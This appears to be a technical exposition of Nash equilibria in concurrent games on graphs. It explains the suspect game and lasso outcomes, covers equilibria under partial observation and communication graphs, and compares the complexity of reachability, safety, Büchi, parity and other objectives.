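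Now let π be the play from s₀ through u to a, where B is the only loser. Eve proposes that A pick 0 and B pick 1, and that C then move to a. Adam can deviate in two places. At s₀ he can send the token to t, which makes A and B the suspects, but B loses at t too. At u he can send it to b, but then C is the only suspect, and C already wins π. Eve wins in both cases.

#### Why Eve also gives instructions to the suspects

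If the suspects are A and B, one of them may be innocent and still following the plan, so the action proposed to each matters if the other is guilty. For example, suppose that at u, instead of C choosing, A and B simultaneously choose "block" or "open". If both open, the token goes to a, where A wins. Otherwise it goes to a state where both lose. Eve proposes that both block. B's block stops A if A was the deviator, and B cannot win from u whatever happens.

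When there are two suspects, the innocent one knows that they did not deviate and can therefore punish the other. The suspect game needs no extra rules to account for this, because it tests each suspect's deviations against the proposed actions of everyone else.

### From winning strategies to equilibria

Bouyer and colleagues connect Eve's strategies with equilibria through an intermediate notion. A strategy profile σ is a *trigger profile* for π if no player can get a better result than π by changing strategy alone, that is, if every player i likes π at least as much as out(σ₋ᵢ, τ) for every strategy τ. The profile σ does not have to produce π. For instance, if every player wins π, then every profile is a trigger profile for it. A Nash equilibrium is exactly a strategy profile that is a trigger profile for its own outcome.

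The main lemma is that Eve has a winning strategy in the suspect game for π exactly when the original game has a trigger profile for π. If Adam always obeys, which corresponds to no player deviating, the play passes through the same states as the outcome of the trigger profile.

Given a trigger profile σ, after each history Eve proposes the joint move that σ prescribes. By the fact about suspects, any player who is still a suspect at the end of a resulting play ρ could have produced ρ by changing only their own strategy. Since σ is a trigger profile for π, no such player prefers ρ to π, so Eve wins.

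Conversely, suppose Eve has a winning strategy. Adam's moves are states, so when Eve follows her strategy, each history of the original game corresponds to exactly one history of the suspect game. This gives a strategy profile in which each player plays their own action from the joint move she proposes there. If player i changes strategy, player i remains a suspect throughout the resulting play. Eve wins that play, so player i does not prefer it to π. The profile is therefore a trigger profile for π.

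The correspondence theorem follows. A play π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if the suspect game for π has a play ρ with these properties:

- the states along ρ are those of π;
- Adam obeys at every step;
- from every position along ρ, Eve has a strategy that wins, taking into account what has already happened.

If π is the outcome of an equilibrium, the lemma gives Eve a winning strategy that produces π whenever Adam obeys, and this strategy still wins from every position it reaches. Conversely, given such a ρ, Eve can make the proposals along ρ while Adam obeys and, once he disobeys, switch to a strategy that wins from the position reached. This strategy wins, and the lemma turns it into a trigger profile that is an equilibrium with outcome π.

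#### What the theorem adds to the earlier test

The positions along ρ include those where Eve has made her proposal and Adam has not yet answered. In matching pennies with the extra action "quit", Eve can win from s₀ before she proposes anything, but not after she proposes the equal choices that lead to "same". The theorem therefore rules out the play to "same".

For prefix-independent objectives, the third condition holds exactly when ρ never leaves the set of positions from which Eve can force a win. In a turn-based game, everyone is a suspect until somebody deviates, and afterwards the only suspect is the player who owns the state where the deviation happened. If player i loses π and is the only suspect, Eve can win exactly when the token is outside player i's winning region Wᵢ. So the theorem reduces to the earlier condition that π must avoid the winning region of every player who loses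 π.

The third condition takes the play so far into account because a player with a safety objective who has already lost gains nothing by deviating.

### Where the theorem applies

The proof does not depend on the number of states, so the theorem also holds for infinite arenas. It also works for any type of objective, because it uses only each player's preferences between plays. Bouyer and colleagues mention games on pushdown systems, which have a stack as memory, and on systems with counters. The remaining difficulty in such cases is solving a two-player turn-based game whose arena or winning condition may be complicated. Timed games also have infinitely many states, and the 2010 paper already studied them using a characterisation of equilibria in possibly infinite concurrent games.

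The theorem requires deterministic transitions and pure strategies. If transitions depend on chance, the game may reach an unexpected state without any player having deviated. If strategies are randomised, an action that looks like a deviation may be one that the player is supposed to choose some of the time. Bouyer and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the construction to these settings, because it is hard even to define the set of suspects.

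An observer may still be able to identify a deviator from the record as a whole. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who take turns reporting "heads" or "tails" and should each be tossing a fair coin. No single report proves that either of them is cheating. The paper studies strategy profiles that reach a given target if everybody follows them, and proves that if a deviation causes the players to miss the target, an outside observer can identify the deviator. The observer uses the complete outcome, whereas the suspect game clears players one transition at a time.

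Only the agreed profile has to use pure strategies. A deviator may randomise, but this does not help, because every play that can result from a randomised deviation can also result from a pure one. So if a losing player loses after every pure deviation, they also lose on every play that a randomised deviation can produce.

The theorem also concerns one deviator at a time. Brenguier adapted the construction to groups in *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013). In his *deviator game*, positions record the players who have actually deviated, and Adam looks for a coalition whose joint deviation helps one of its members or harms somebody outside it. As Bouyer notes, the deviator game assumes that everybody can see the actions, so there is no doubt about who deviated.

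### Why the suspect game stays small

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the number of positions that can occur in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the original game, as long as the input contains the full transition table. The bound needs a proof because each position includes a set of players as well as a state. With 20 players there are 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million, and each could in principle occur with each state.

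In a turn-based game, a deviation leaves at most one suspect, so with 20 players only 22 sets of suspects can occur: everyone, each player alone, and the empty set.

Suppose Adam first disobeys in some state s of a concurrent game. Every suspect had at least two actions available in s, because a player with only one action cannot deviate. If k players had a choice in s, the table for s has an entry for each combination of their actions, so it has at least 2ᵏ entries. Every set of suspects that can occur from then on is a subset of these k players, so there are at most 2ᵏ such sets. The table therefore has at least as many entries as there are such sets.

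Adding this up over all states gives an explicit bound. Let n be the number of states and N the total number of entries in the transition table. At most N different sets can occur after a deviation, and before one there is only the set of all players. There are n states in which Eve may have to propose a move, and N combinations of a state and a proposed move to which Adam may have to respond. So the suspect game has at most

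(n + N) · (1 + N)

positions. The argument fails if the input describes the table by a short formula instead, and a later section returns to the cost of doing so.

We also need to avoid building a new game for each of the infinitely many reference plays. Bouyer and colleagues observe that the arena of the suspect game depends only on the original game, and that π affects only the winning condition. When players simply win or lose, this condition depends only on the set L of players who lose π. Eve wins if every player in L who remains a suspect loses the new play. Reference plays with the same losers therefore give the same suspect game, so an algorithm can build one arena, choose a set L, and solve the resulting game. The complexity of solving it depends on the objectives.

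### Why a short lasso is enough

An equilibrium outcome is an infinite path and may never settle into a pattern. Bouyer and colleagues show that we can replace it with a lasso, a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever, with the same payoff. If the game has n states, the initial path and the cycle each have length at most n². The result holds whenever each player's payoff depends only on which states the play visits and which it visits infinitely often. All eight types of objective from the first section have this property.

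Cutting the loops out of the original play may remove a state that a player needs. The choice of joint moves also matters, because two joint moves can lead to the same state but leave different players with profitable deviations. The construction therefore copies joint moves from the equilibrium.

Let σ be an equilibrium with outcome ρ. Build the new path from the same starting state by repeating the following steps.

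1. Find the first state on ρ that the new path has not visited yet. This is the target.
2. Find the last time that ρ was in the current state before it reached the target.
3. Make the joint move that σ prescribed at that point.

The next state is then either the target or a state that the new path has already visited, because the target is the first new state on ρ. The new path never repeats a state on the way to a target, because each copied move comes from a later point in ρ than the one before, and the second step always skips to the last occurrence of the current state. The new path reaches at most n − 1 targets and needs at most 1 + n(n−1)/2 states to visit them all.

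The same method gives the cycle when applied to a part of ρ that starts late enough. By that point, ρ has visited every state it ever visits, and from then on it visits only states that it visits infinitely often. A few more copied moves connect the path to the cycle and the end of the cycle to its beginning. Each part has length at most n². The lasso visits the same states as ρ, and the same states infinitely often, so every player gets the same payoff.

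The lasso also has to be an equilibrium outcome. Suppose a player deviates from it at some point. That point has a matching point on ρ, where σ prescribed the same joint move from the same state. The other players respond as σ prescribes for the same deviation at the matching point. The lasso and ρ have visited the same set of states up to these points, and the plays after the deviation are identical, so the deviator gets the same payoff as from deviating at the matching point on ρ. Since σ is an equilibrium, the deviator does not gain.

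The length of the cycle can have to grow with the square of n. For example, suppose a game has a corridor of ten states whose last state branches to ten rooms, each of which leads back to the start of the corridor. Ten players have Büchi objectives, each with a different room as the target. For all ten to win, the token has to keep visiting every room. Each visit takes 11 steps, so the cycle needs at least 110 steps in a game with only 20 states. The n² bound is 400.

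## How does the answer depend on what the players can observe?

The suspect game assumes that players react only to the states the token visits. In a real system they may see more, such as a log of every action, or less. For example, a phone on a crowded network may detect only how busy it is.

Letting players observe more can add equilibria but never removes any. The players can keep the same strategies and ignore the extra information. Because the others' strategies are fixed, a deviator who uses the extra information can only produce plays that were already possible by choosing the same actions in the same order. In *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) prove that equilibria are preserved in this way for players who see actions as well as states.

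### When everybody sees the actions

If all actions are visible, the other players immediately know who deviated, even if the token moves to the expected state. They can then play a strategy that punishes that player specifically, as in a turn-based game.

When the objectives are prefix-independent, a play π with given joint moves is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, for every player i who loses π, the coalition of the other players can keep player i from winning from every state that player i could reach by changing their own action at any one step of π. If this condition holds, the coalition starts punishing player i from whichever state the deviation leads to. If it fails at some step, player i can deviate there, and no joint strategy of the others defeats every continuation.

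As matching pennies showed, the coalition must be able to stop player i, and the test depends on the joint moves along π as well as the states. But there is no need for sets of suspects, and an algorithm can solve one zero-sum game per player on the original arena, with the coalition announcing its move first.

### The same behaviour, different equilibria

Seeing only states sounds like a clear assumption, but its effect depends on how the modeller draws the graph. Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of strategy by what a player's choice may depend on:

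- a *computation-based* strategy depends on the joint moves so far;
- a *run-based* strategy depends on the states so far, as in the suspect game;
- a *trace-based* strategy depends only on the labels of those states, where a label lists the basic facts that hold in a state, such as "request answered".

Before analysing a system, verification tools often shrink it by merging states that behave alike. Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same label and every joint move leads from them to states that are also bisimilar. Merging such states never changes which temporal-logic formulas the system satisfies, but Gutierrez and colleagues show that it can remove every equilibrium.

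Their example has three players. In the first round, players 1 and 2 each pick a or b. If the picks are equal, the game ends and only player 3 wins. If they differ, there is a second round in which player 3 names one of the other two and plays matching pennies against that player, with all choices made at once. Player 3 wins if the two choices match, and the named player wins if they differ. The player who is not named loses.

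In the original system, the second round has two copies. The token goes to s₁ if player 1 picked b and player 2 picked a, and to s₁′ if player 1 picked a and player 2 picked b. Suppose players 1 and 2 both pick a, and player 3 plans to name player 2 at s₁ and player 1 at s₁′. If player 1 switches to b, the token reaches s₁, player 3 names player 2, and player 1 still loses. If player 2 switches instead, the token reaches s₁′, player 3 names player 1, and player 2 still loses. Player 3 already wins, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

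The states s₁ and s₁′ are bisimilar, so a tool may merge them. Player 3 then needs a single plan for the second round. Whichever of players 1 and 2 the plan names can switch in the first round and then pick the action that beats player 3's choice, so no equilibrium ends after the first round. None reaches the second round either, because the loser of the matching pennies there would rather switch. The merged game therefore has no equilibrium in run-based strategies.

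Whether an equilibrium exists depends on what information strategies may use. With computation-based strategies, both versions have an equilibrium because player 3 sees who switched. With trace-based strategies, neither has one because s₁ and s₁′ carry the same label. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that bisimilar games always have the same equilibria in both of these models, and also with run-based strategies that must choose the same action after any two histories whose states are bisimilar step by step.

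Ordinary run-based strategies are also safe in a two-player game whose goals depend only on labels. If a player loses in an equilibrium of such a game, the opponent has a winning strategy, and winning strategies carry over between bisimilar systems. This fails if goals can depend on actions. In the two-player counterexample, player 1 can enter the second round by playing b or c, and player 2's defence after b does not work after c. Player 2 knows which defence to use if b and c lead to different states, but has to guess if a tool merges those states.

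One response is to require players to act the same way in bisimilar states, on the grounds that they can see no more of the system's internal structure than an outside observer can. The other is to keep run-based strategies and take care when simplifying the graph. That care matters for timed games, where algorithms replace an infinite arena with a finite one, so the equivalence they use must preserve equilibria as well as behaviour.

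### Hearing it from the neighbours

In an intermediate case, each player sees the actions of only some of the others. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) models this with a second graph whose vertices are the players. An edge from a to b means that b sees a's actions and receives a's messages. All players still see the states. A graph with no edges gives the setting of the suspect game, and a complete graph makes all actions visible.

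In one example, five players agree on a play that pays 1 each to players 2, 3 and 4. Any one of these three can raise their own payoff to 2 by repeatedly deviating alone. Players 0 and 1 always get 0, so they are willing to punish a deviator. Together they can move the token to one of three states, which give nothing to players 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The pair of actions they choose determines the state, so both need to know who deviated.

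| Who sees whom | If 4 deviates | If 3 deviates | If 2 deviates | Can the agreed play be an equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 sees 4, 4 sees 3, 1 sees 0 | 0 sees it and tells 1 | 4 sees it and tells 0, who tells 1 | nobody reports anything, so it must be 2 | yes |
| 0 sees 3 and 4, 1 sees 0 | 0 sees it and tells 1 | 0 sees it and tells 1 | nobody reports anything, so it must be 2 | yes |
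| 0 sees 4, 1 sees 0, nobody outside the pair sees 2 or 3 | 0 sees it and tells 1 | 0 and 1 cannot tell 3 from 2 | 0 and 1 cannot tell 2 from 3 | no |

Players 0 and 1 can identify player 2 as the deviator by waiting, even if nobody sees the deviation, because a report about player 3 or 4 would have arrived by then. Waiting does not hurt them here, since the deviator has to keep deviating to profit.

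Players may send any messages they like, but Bouyer and Thomasset prove that if an equilibrium with a given payoff exists, there is also one that uses a simple protocol. Nobody sends anything while the token stays on the agreed play. When it leaves, everyone who saw the deviator act announces the deviator's name, and each player who receives the name passes it on. Payoffs depend only on the states visited, so the only useful information is who deviated, and no other protocol spreads the name faster. The other players can ignore anything the deviator sends. If a deviation keeps the token on the agreed play, they can ignore it until it has a visible effect.

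To decide whether an equilibrium exists, Bouyer and Thomasset extend the suspect game to an *epistemic game*, whose positions record what the players know. For each possible deviator, a position records which players have received that deviator's name and whom each of the others still suspects. Eve proposes one joint move for each possible deviator, and she must give a player the same action in any two cases that the player cannot tell apart. Adam then picks the next state. An equilibrium with payoff p exists exactly when Eve has a strategy that yields p if Adam follows her proposals and never gives a possible deviator more than that player's payoff in p.

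With n states, a transition table of size N and a communication graph in which no finite distance exceeds D, Eve has at most n + n·N²·(D + 2) positions. Only the number of proposals she can make can grow exponentially, since each may contain several joint moves. Bouyer and Thomasset state that the whole game has polynomial size if every action is always available and the number of players is logarithmic in the size of the input, but their general bound gives only about N^(log N) in that case, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Whenever the size is polynomial, they obtain a polynomial-space algorithm for the constrained problem with parity objectives.

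#### Which graphs are good enough?

A general answer is known for repeated games, in which the players face the same payoff matrix in every round. Bouyer and Thomasset took their setting from Renault and Tomala (1998), where players see only their neighbours' actions and cannot send messages. The players agree in advance on a sequence of actions to stand for each player's name, and they report a deviator by playing that player's sequence. This works in general exactly when the communication graph is *2-connected*, which means it stays connected if any single player is removed. Otherwise the deviator might be the only link between two groups of players and could stop the report from passing between them.

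Coded sequences take time. This does no lasting harm in a repeated game, but in a game on an arena, the token may meanwhile enter a part of the arena where punishment is no longer possible. Whether a communication graph is sufficient therefore depends on the arena and on the play the players want to sustain. As the example shows, a communication graph that is not connected may be enough.

### When players do not see the state

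So far, all players have known where the token is. Bouyer drops this assumption in her work on public signals. After each joint move, all players receive the same signal, which may depend on the actions and the new state. Each player also remembers their own past actions. If the signal is the new state, the setting is again that of the suspect game.

After a deviation, the coalition may not know whether anyone deviated, who did, or where the token is. In a three-player example, the agreed first move leads to a state v₂ and a yellow signal.

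- If player 2 switches, the token goes to v₁, but the signal is still yellow. Players 1 and 3 notice nothing and continue as they would from v₂.
- If player 1 switches, the token goes to v₄, and if player 3 switches, it goes to v₅. Both give a green signal. Player 2 knows that something went wrong but not which of the two it was, and so has to choose one action that works in both states.
- Players 1 and 3 know more. Whichever of them is innocent knows that the other deviated, and so knows where the token is. Player 3 can therefore choose one punishment in v₄, and player 1 can choose another in v₅.

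The epistemic game for this setting records, for each player A, the set of states where the token could be if A has deviated. It also records the state where the token is if nobody has deviated, as long as the signals are consistent with that. Eve proposes a joint move for every combination of a possible deviator and a possible state. Each player's action must be the same in all combinations where that player is not the deviator, because only the deviator can tell the combinations apart. Adam then picks a signal instead of a state. Bouyer proves that an equilibrium with payoff p exists exactly when Eve has a winning strategy for p.

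Because the positions contain sets of states, the epistemic game can be exponentially larger than the original. When the signals alone determine who wins, Bouyer solves the constrained problem for parity objectives in exponential space. She also proves that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, even for two players with Büchi objectives. The game in her hardness proof is turn-based. With full information, the constrained problem for turn-based Büchi games takes polynomial time, so the hardness comes from the hidden information.

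In that proof, the two players simulate a computation on a tape of limited length, and Eve has to state the contents of each cell when the computation reaches it. Adam picks one cell at the start and checks her statements about it. Eve does not know which cell he picked, so she has to remember the whole tape, which can have exponentially many possible contents.

### When players receive different signals

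Once players can receive private signals, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves it for all games. Bouyer shows this for three players, even when the signals reveal who wins. Her proof starts from the undecidable question of whether two players who see different things can cooperate to reach a target whatever a third player does. When the two share that objective and the third has the opposite one, they can force a win if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which they both win. The matching-pennies gadget from the second section then extends the result to the plain existence problem.

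The difficulty comes from what the team members know about each other. According to *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014), Finkbeiner and Schewe traced undecidability to *information forks*, which let the players' knowledge diverge over an unbounded number of rounds. Without a fork, the players can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as the next, and the team problem is decidable. The 2014 paper gives another decidable case that requires no such ranking.

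Ranked information also helps in deciding whether equilibria exist. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) gives an algorithm for a logic that can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm requires strategies named later in the formula to use finer observations than those named earlier.

The existence problem is easier with two players than with three. In *Rational Synthesis Under Imperfect Information*, Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2018) study turn-based games on finite graphs with imperfectly informed players. Even these turn-based games may have no equilibrium. For example, if player A picks heads or tails and player B then picks without seeing A's choice, they are playing matching pennies. Filiot and colleagues prove that the existence problem for two players with parity objectives is EXPTIME-complete.

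Numerical payoffs can make the constrained problem undecidable even for two players who receive the same public signal. Bouyer proves this when each player's payoff is the long-run average of numbers that depend on the player's own actions as well as on the signal. Her proof uses the undecidable question of whether a player who sees nothing of the game can keep such an average above zero. If the public signal alone determines the averages, the problem is decidable in exponential space.

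## Which objectives become harder when players move simultaneously?

In a turn-based game, only one player can be responsible for a deviation, so the other players have only one objective to defeat. When players move simultaneously, there may be several suspects, and Eve needs a single strategy that ensures every suspect who loses the original play also loses the new one. So whether an objective becomes harder depends on how hard it is to defeat several players with that objective at once.

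For some objectives, simultaneous moves don't make the constrained existence problem harder. Keeping the token away from three players' targets, for example, is the same task as keeping it away from the union of those targets. Parity objectives don't combine in this way, and the problem does become harder for them.

### The costs side by side

Bouyer and colleagues determined the complexity of the constrained problem for finite concurrent games with any number of players. The table compares their results with those for turn-based games. P∥ᴺᴾ, defined below, is the class P with parallel NP queries.

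| Objective | Turn-based | Simultaneous moves | Harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | NP-complete | no |
| Safety | NP-complete | NP-complete | no |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete | no |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete | no |
| Parity | NP-complete | P∥ᴺᴾ-complete | yes, unless NP = co-NP |
| Streett | NP-complete | P∥ᴺᴾ-hard, in PSPACE | yes, unless NP = co-NP |
| Rabin | P∥ᴺᴾ-complete (argued below) | P∥ᴺᴾ-complete | no |
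| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | no |
| Circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | no |

The last row has a new type of objective, the *circuit* objective, which is a Boolean circuit with one input for each state. An input is true if the play visits that state infinitely often, and the player wins if the circuit's output is true.

An algorithm for a problem in Pᴺᴾ can query an NP solver repeatedly, and each query may depend on earlier answers. In *P with parallel NP queries*, the algorithm must submit all its queries before it receives any answers. It can then do any polynomial-time computation on the answers. For example, an algorithm can determine whether a list of formulas contains an even number of satisfiable ones by submitting them all and counting the yes answers. The class contains NP, since one query is enough for an NP problem, and co-NP, since the algorithm can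 reverse the answer. It equals NP exactly when NP = co-NP.

Nobody has proved that these classes differ, so "harder" here means harder under the usual assumptions. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) still lists P versus NP as an open problem, and if P = NP, then every problem in P∥ᴺᴾ has a polynomial-time algorithm.

When players take turns, the answer to the plain existence problem is always yes. When they move simultaneously, Bouyer and colleagues prove the same bounds for plain existence as for constrained existence in every row of the table.

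### Reachability

For a given candidate play, a position of the suspect game is *bad* if the token is in the target of a player who loses that play and is still a suspect. Eve can win the suspect game exactly when she can avoid bad positions forever.

Eve wins if she avoids every position where a current suspect has reached their target. If she enters such a position, she loses, because Adam can obey every proposal from then on. This keeps everyone on the list of suspects, including the player who reached their target, who might otherwise have dropped off it and stopped mattering to Eve. Eve is therefore playing an ordinary safety game with one set to avoid, however many suspects there are.

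The algorithm has three steps.

1. Guess a lasso in the suspect game along which Adam always obeys, and check that its payoff meets the bounds.
2. Work backwards from the bad positions to find every position from which Adam can force a visit to one. Eve can win from all the others.
3. Check that the lasso stays among the positions from which Eve can win, including those where she has made a proposal and Adam has not yet answered.

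The lasso has polynomial length and the suspect game has polynomial size, so the problem is in NP.

For example, A and B both lose the play to t in the earlier game where C cannot tell which of them deviated. Both of C's moves at u lead to a bad position, so step 2 marks u as lost for Eve when A and B are the suspects. Step 2 also marks the position where Eve has just proposed equal picks, because Adam can answer with u. The lasso passes through that position, so the algorithm rejects the lasso.

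#### Where the difficulty comes from

The problem is NP-hard because of the turn-based reduction from the first section, in which one player sets the variables and each clause has a player of its own. Take the formula

(x or not y or z) and (not x or not y or not z).

Player A moves the token past three forks, visiting either a variable or its negation at each, and the token then stays in a final state. The target of C₁ consists of the states x, "not y" and z, and that of C₂ consists of "not x", "not y" and "not z". A's target is the starting state, so A always wins.

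A has eight possible paths. C₂ loses only on the path through x, y and z, and C₁ loses only on the path through "not x", y and "not z", so both win on the other six. All eight paths are equilibrium outcomes, because A has nothing to gain by changing path and the other players have no choices to make. With 50 variables there would be 2⁵⁰ paths, and finding one on which every clause player wins is the satisfiability problem.

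This hardness therefore does not come from simultaneous moves. They matter only for the plain existence problem, where the reduction needs one matching-pennies gadget for each of the two clause players.

### Safety and co-Büchi

A safety player loses only if the token visits one of that player's unsafe states, so Eve has to visit states to defeat safety players, rather than avoid them. For each player in L, she has to reach either a state that is unsafe for that player or a position in which that player is no longer a suspect.

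Visiting several places is harder than avoiding several, because Eve's best move may depend on which places she has already visited. The standard solution makes one copy of the arena for each set of places she may have visited. Three places to visit require 8 copies, and 20 require more than a million (2²⁰). This two-player problem is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for an unlimited number of places.

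The earlier bound on suspects limits the number of copies. If k suspects remain after a deviation, the transition table has at least 2ᵏ entries, so the input is at least as large as the number of copies. For example, if 20 players lose the candidate play but only three had a choice at the point of deviation, 8 copies are enough.

The algorithm takes advantage of this by guessing a lasso and going through it step by step, instead of solving the suspect game from the beginning, where everybody is still a suspect. For each state to which Adam could divert the token, it lists the players who lose on the lasso, are still suspects after the diversion, and have not yet visited an unsafe state. It then checks that Eve can defeat the players on this list. There are polynomially many diversions to check, and each check takes polynomial time, so the problem remains in NP.

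The formula game also shows that the problem is NP-hard. The clause players' targets become their unsafe states, and the constraint now requires all clause players to lose.

A co-Büchi player loses if the token visits that player's set infinitely often, so Eve must visit several sets infinitely often. This is easier than the safety case because she can visit the sets in a fixed order and start again after the last. Any play that visits all the sets infinitely often completes this cycle infinitely often. A counter that records which set comes next therefore replaces the record of everything visited so far, and k goals need only k + 1 copies of the arena. A fixed order fails for safety players because a single visit is enough to make them lose, and the arena may allow a visit to the second player's set only before the first's.

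Eve's game can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any number of co-Büchi suspects, and the guess-and-check algorithm for reachability also works here. The NP-hardness proof for co-Büchi objectives already used turn-based games.

### Büchi

Bouyer and colleagues treated Büchi objectives in a conference paper, *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Büchi Objectives* (2011), before the longer article of 2015. As with reachability, several suspects are no harder to defeat than one. The set of suspects eventually stops changing, so Eve wins exactly when bad positions occur only finitely often, which is a single co-Büchi condition. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute the positions from which Eve can win.

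Guessing a lasso would only show that the problem is in NP. To solve it in polynomial time, the algorithm extends the turn-based search through strongly connected components. Deleting states is enough in a turn-based game, but when players move simultaneously, a state can be harmless while one of its outgoing edges is not, so the algorithm also deletes edges.

As before, the algorithm deletes the targets of all players who have to lose, splits the rest into components, tests each component and repeats the process on whatever remains. Only the test is new. It treats the players with no target in the component as losers and computes the positions from which Eve can win against them. It deletes every state from which she cannot win, and it deletes an edge if, for every joint move that leads along it, Adam has a reply that beats her. If the test deletes nothing from a component, that component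 is a solution provided that it has a target for each player who has to win and the token can reach the component while staying in positions from which Eve can win.

These deletions never destroy a solution. A larger component has no more losers than a smaller one inside it, so Eve can defeat them at least as easily. A state or edge that fails the test for one component therefore also fails it for every smaller component inside that one. With n states, there are at most n² rounds of splitting.

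#### An example with a deleted edge

In state s₀, player A picks heads or tails, and player B picks heads, tails or "close". If B closes, the token goes to state "closed" and then back to s₀. Otherwise, if the picks differ, the token goes to "different" and back to s₀, and if they match, it goes to "same" and stays there. A has a Büchi objective with target "same", and B has one with target "different". We want to know whether there is an equilibrium in which A loses.

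The algorithm deletes "same". The states s₀, "different" and "closed" form one component, in which B has a target and A does not, so A is the only loser. Eve can win from s₀ because B can close forever and A cannot prevent it. But the edge from s₀ to "different" requires different picks, and A could switch, which would send the token to "same" for good. The algorithm therefore deletes this edge and keeps s₀.

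Only s₀ and "closed" remain of the cycle, and B has no target there either. Eve must now defeat B as well as A, and she cannot, because whatever A's strategy is, B can pick the opposite of A's choice in every round and visit "different" infinitely often. The algorithm deletes s₀, nothing is left, and so there is no equilibrium in which A loses. There is also none in which A wins, because the token would have to end up in "same", and B could prevent that by picking the opposite of A's choice.

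The problem is also P-hard, so it probably cannot be solved much faster in parallel. The proof turns the evaluation of a circuit of "and" and "or" gates into a two-player game. One player chooses which input to follow at each "or" gate and tries to reach a circuit input that is true, while the other chooses at each "and" gate and tries to reach one that is false.

### Parity

To defeat one parity player, Eve must ensure that the smallest number occurring infinitely often is odd. Adding 1 to every number turns this into a parity objective. In a turn-based game, punishing a deviator therefore means winning a single parity game, a problem in UP ∩ co-UP. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that takes on the order of n^(log m + 6) steps for n states and m different numbers, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

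With several suspects, Eve has to satisfy several parity conditions in one play. These combine into a Streett objective, but in general not into a single parity condition. A parity player loses if, whenever the play visits an even number infinitely often, it also visits some smaller odd number infinitely often. This condition is a list of Streett pairs, and the lists for several players can be joined. However, deciding whether Eve can win a game with a Streett objective is co-NP-complete.

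#### A game with two suspects

A game from the hardness proof of Bouyer and colleagues shows why two parity suspects can be much harder to defeat than one. It uses a formula with three literals per clause. In each round, player A₁ picks a clause, then A₂ and A₃ simultaneously each pick a number from 0 to 2. The sum of their numbers modulo 3 determines which of the clause's literals the token visits. Whatever number one of them picks, the other can still choose any of the three literals.

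For each variable xⱼ (j = 1, 2, …), the state xⱼ carries the number 2j for A₂ and 2j − 1 for A₃, and the numbers are swapped for the state "not xⱼ". Only the lowest-numbered variable that the token visits infinitely often matters. A₂ wins if the token keeps visiting only the plain form of that variable, A₃ wins if it keeps visiting only the negation, and both lose if it keeps visiting both. (The printed numbers differ slightly, and with them both players would win in this last case.)

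If the formula is not satisfiable, A₁ remembers which literal of each variable the token visited last and treats it as the variable's current truth value. These values always make at least one clause false, and A₁ picks such a clause. Whichever literal the token then visits, the value of its variable flips. Every variable visited infinitely often therefore appears in both forms infinitely often, so A₂ and A₃ both lose, whatever they do. For the formula "x and not x", A₁ alternates between the two clauses.

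Suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula. In every round, either A₂ or A₃ could alone steer the token to a literal that is true under this assignment, and the resulting play is the same whichever of them does so. Each variable appears in only one form in that play, so either A₂ or A₃ wins it. That player can therefore profitably deviate from any profile in which both lose.

When A₁ wins every play, the formula is unsatisfiable if and only if this game has an equilibrium in which A₂ and A₃ lose. In the suspect game, A₂ and A₃ remain suspects throughout, and Adam effectively picks the literal. Eve could defeat A₂ alone by steering towards one form of a variable, or A₃ alone by steering towards the other, but she needs a single strategy that works against both.

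#### An algorithm with one batch of questions

A guess-and-check algorithm can guess a lasso, but it must also confirm that Eve can win after every deviation, and this may have no short certificate. If Adam can win, there is a short certificate, namely a winning strategy that depends only on the current position, which the algorithm can check in polynomial time.

Bouyer and colleagues get around this by counting. After a deviation, only polynomially many combinations of a suspect set and a set of losers within it are possible, because of the size of the transition table. Each combination has a region of positions from which Eve can win. Let M be the total size of these regions. Given M, an NP algorithm could proceed as follows.

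1. Guess all the regions, and check that their sizes add up to M.
2. For every position outside a guessed region, guess a strategy for Adam and check that it wins.
3. Guess a lasso that meets the bounds, and check that every deviation from it leads into the appropriate region.

The second step guarantees that Adam wins from every position outside each guessed region, so each guessed region contains the true one. If the true regions have 4 and 7 positions, any guess that passes this step has at least 11 positions in total, and one with exactly 11 is correct.

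The algorithm finds M by querying, for each combination and each position, whether Eve can win. In the same batch, it includes the NP question above for every possible value of M, of which there are polynomially many. It then adds up M from the first set of answers and uses the answer to the NP question for that value. Because it makes all the queries in parallel, the problem is in P∥ᴺᴾ. The argument also works for Rabin objectives, because defeating several Rabin players is also a Streett objective.

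#### Why this is the best possible

To show that parity games are P∥ᴺᴾ-hard, Bouyer and colleagues reduce from the P∥ᴺᴾ-complete problem of deciding whether a list contains an even number of satisfiable formulas. In their game, A₁ goes through the list repeatedly and chooses one of two branches for each formula.

- On the "satisfiable" branch, A₁ passes through the turn-based co-Büchi game from the first section and picks a literal for each clause. If A₁ keeps contradicting itself, one of the variable players leaves for a sink. So A₁ can keep using this branch only if the formula is satisfiable.
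- On the "unsatisfiable" branch, the token passes a state where A₂ or A₃ could, alone, divert it into the game with two suspects. If the formula is satisfiable, one of them gains by doing so.

The arena's states record whether A₁ has chosen the "satisfiable" branch an even or odd number of times, and A₁ can return to the start only if the total is even. A₁ wins by returning infinitely often. So an equilibrium in which A₁ wins and A₂ and A₃ lose exists exactly when the number of satisfiable formulas is even.

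#### The exact difference

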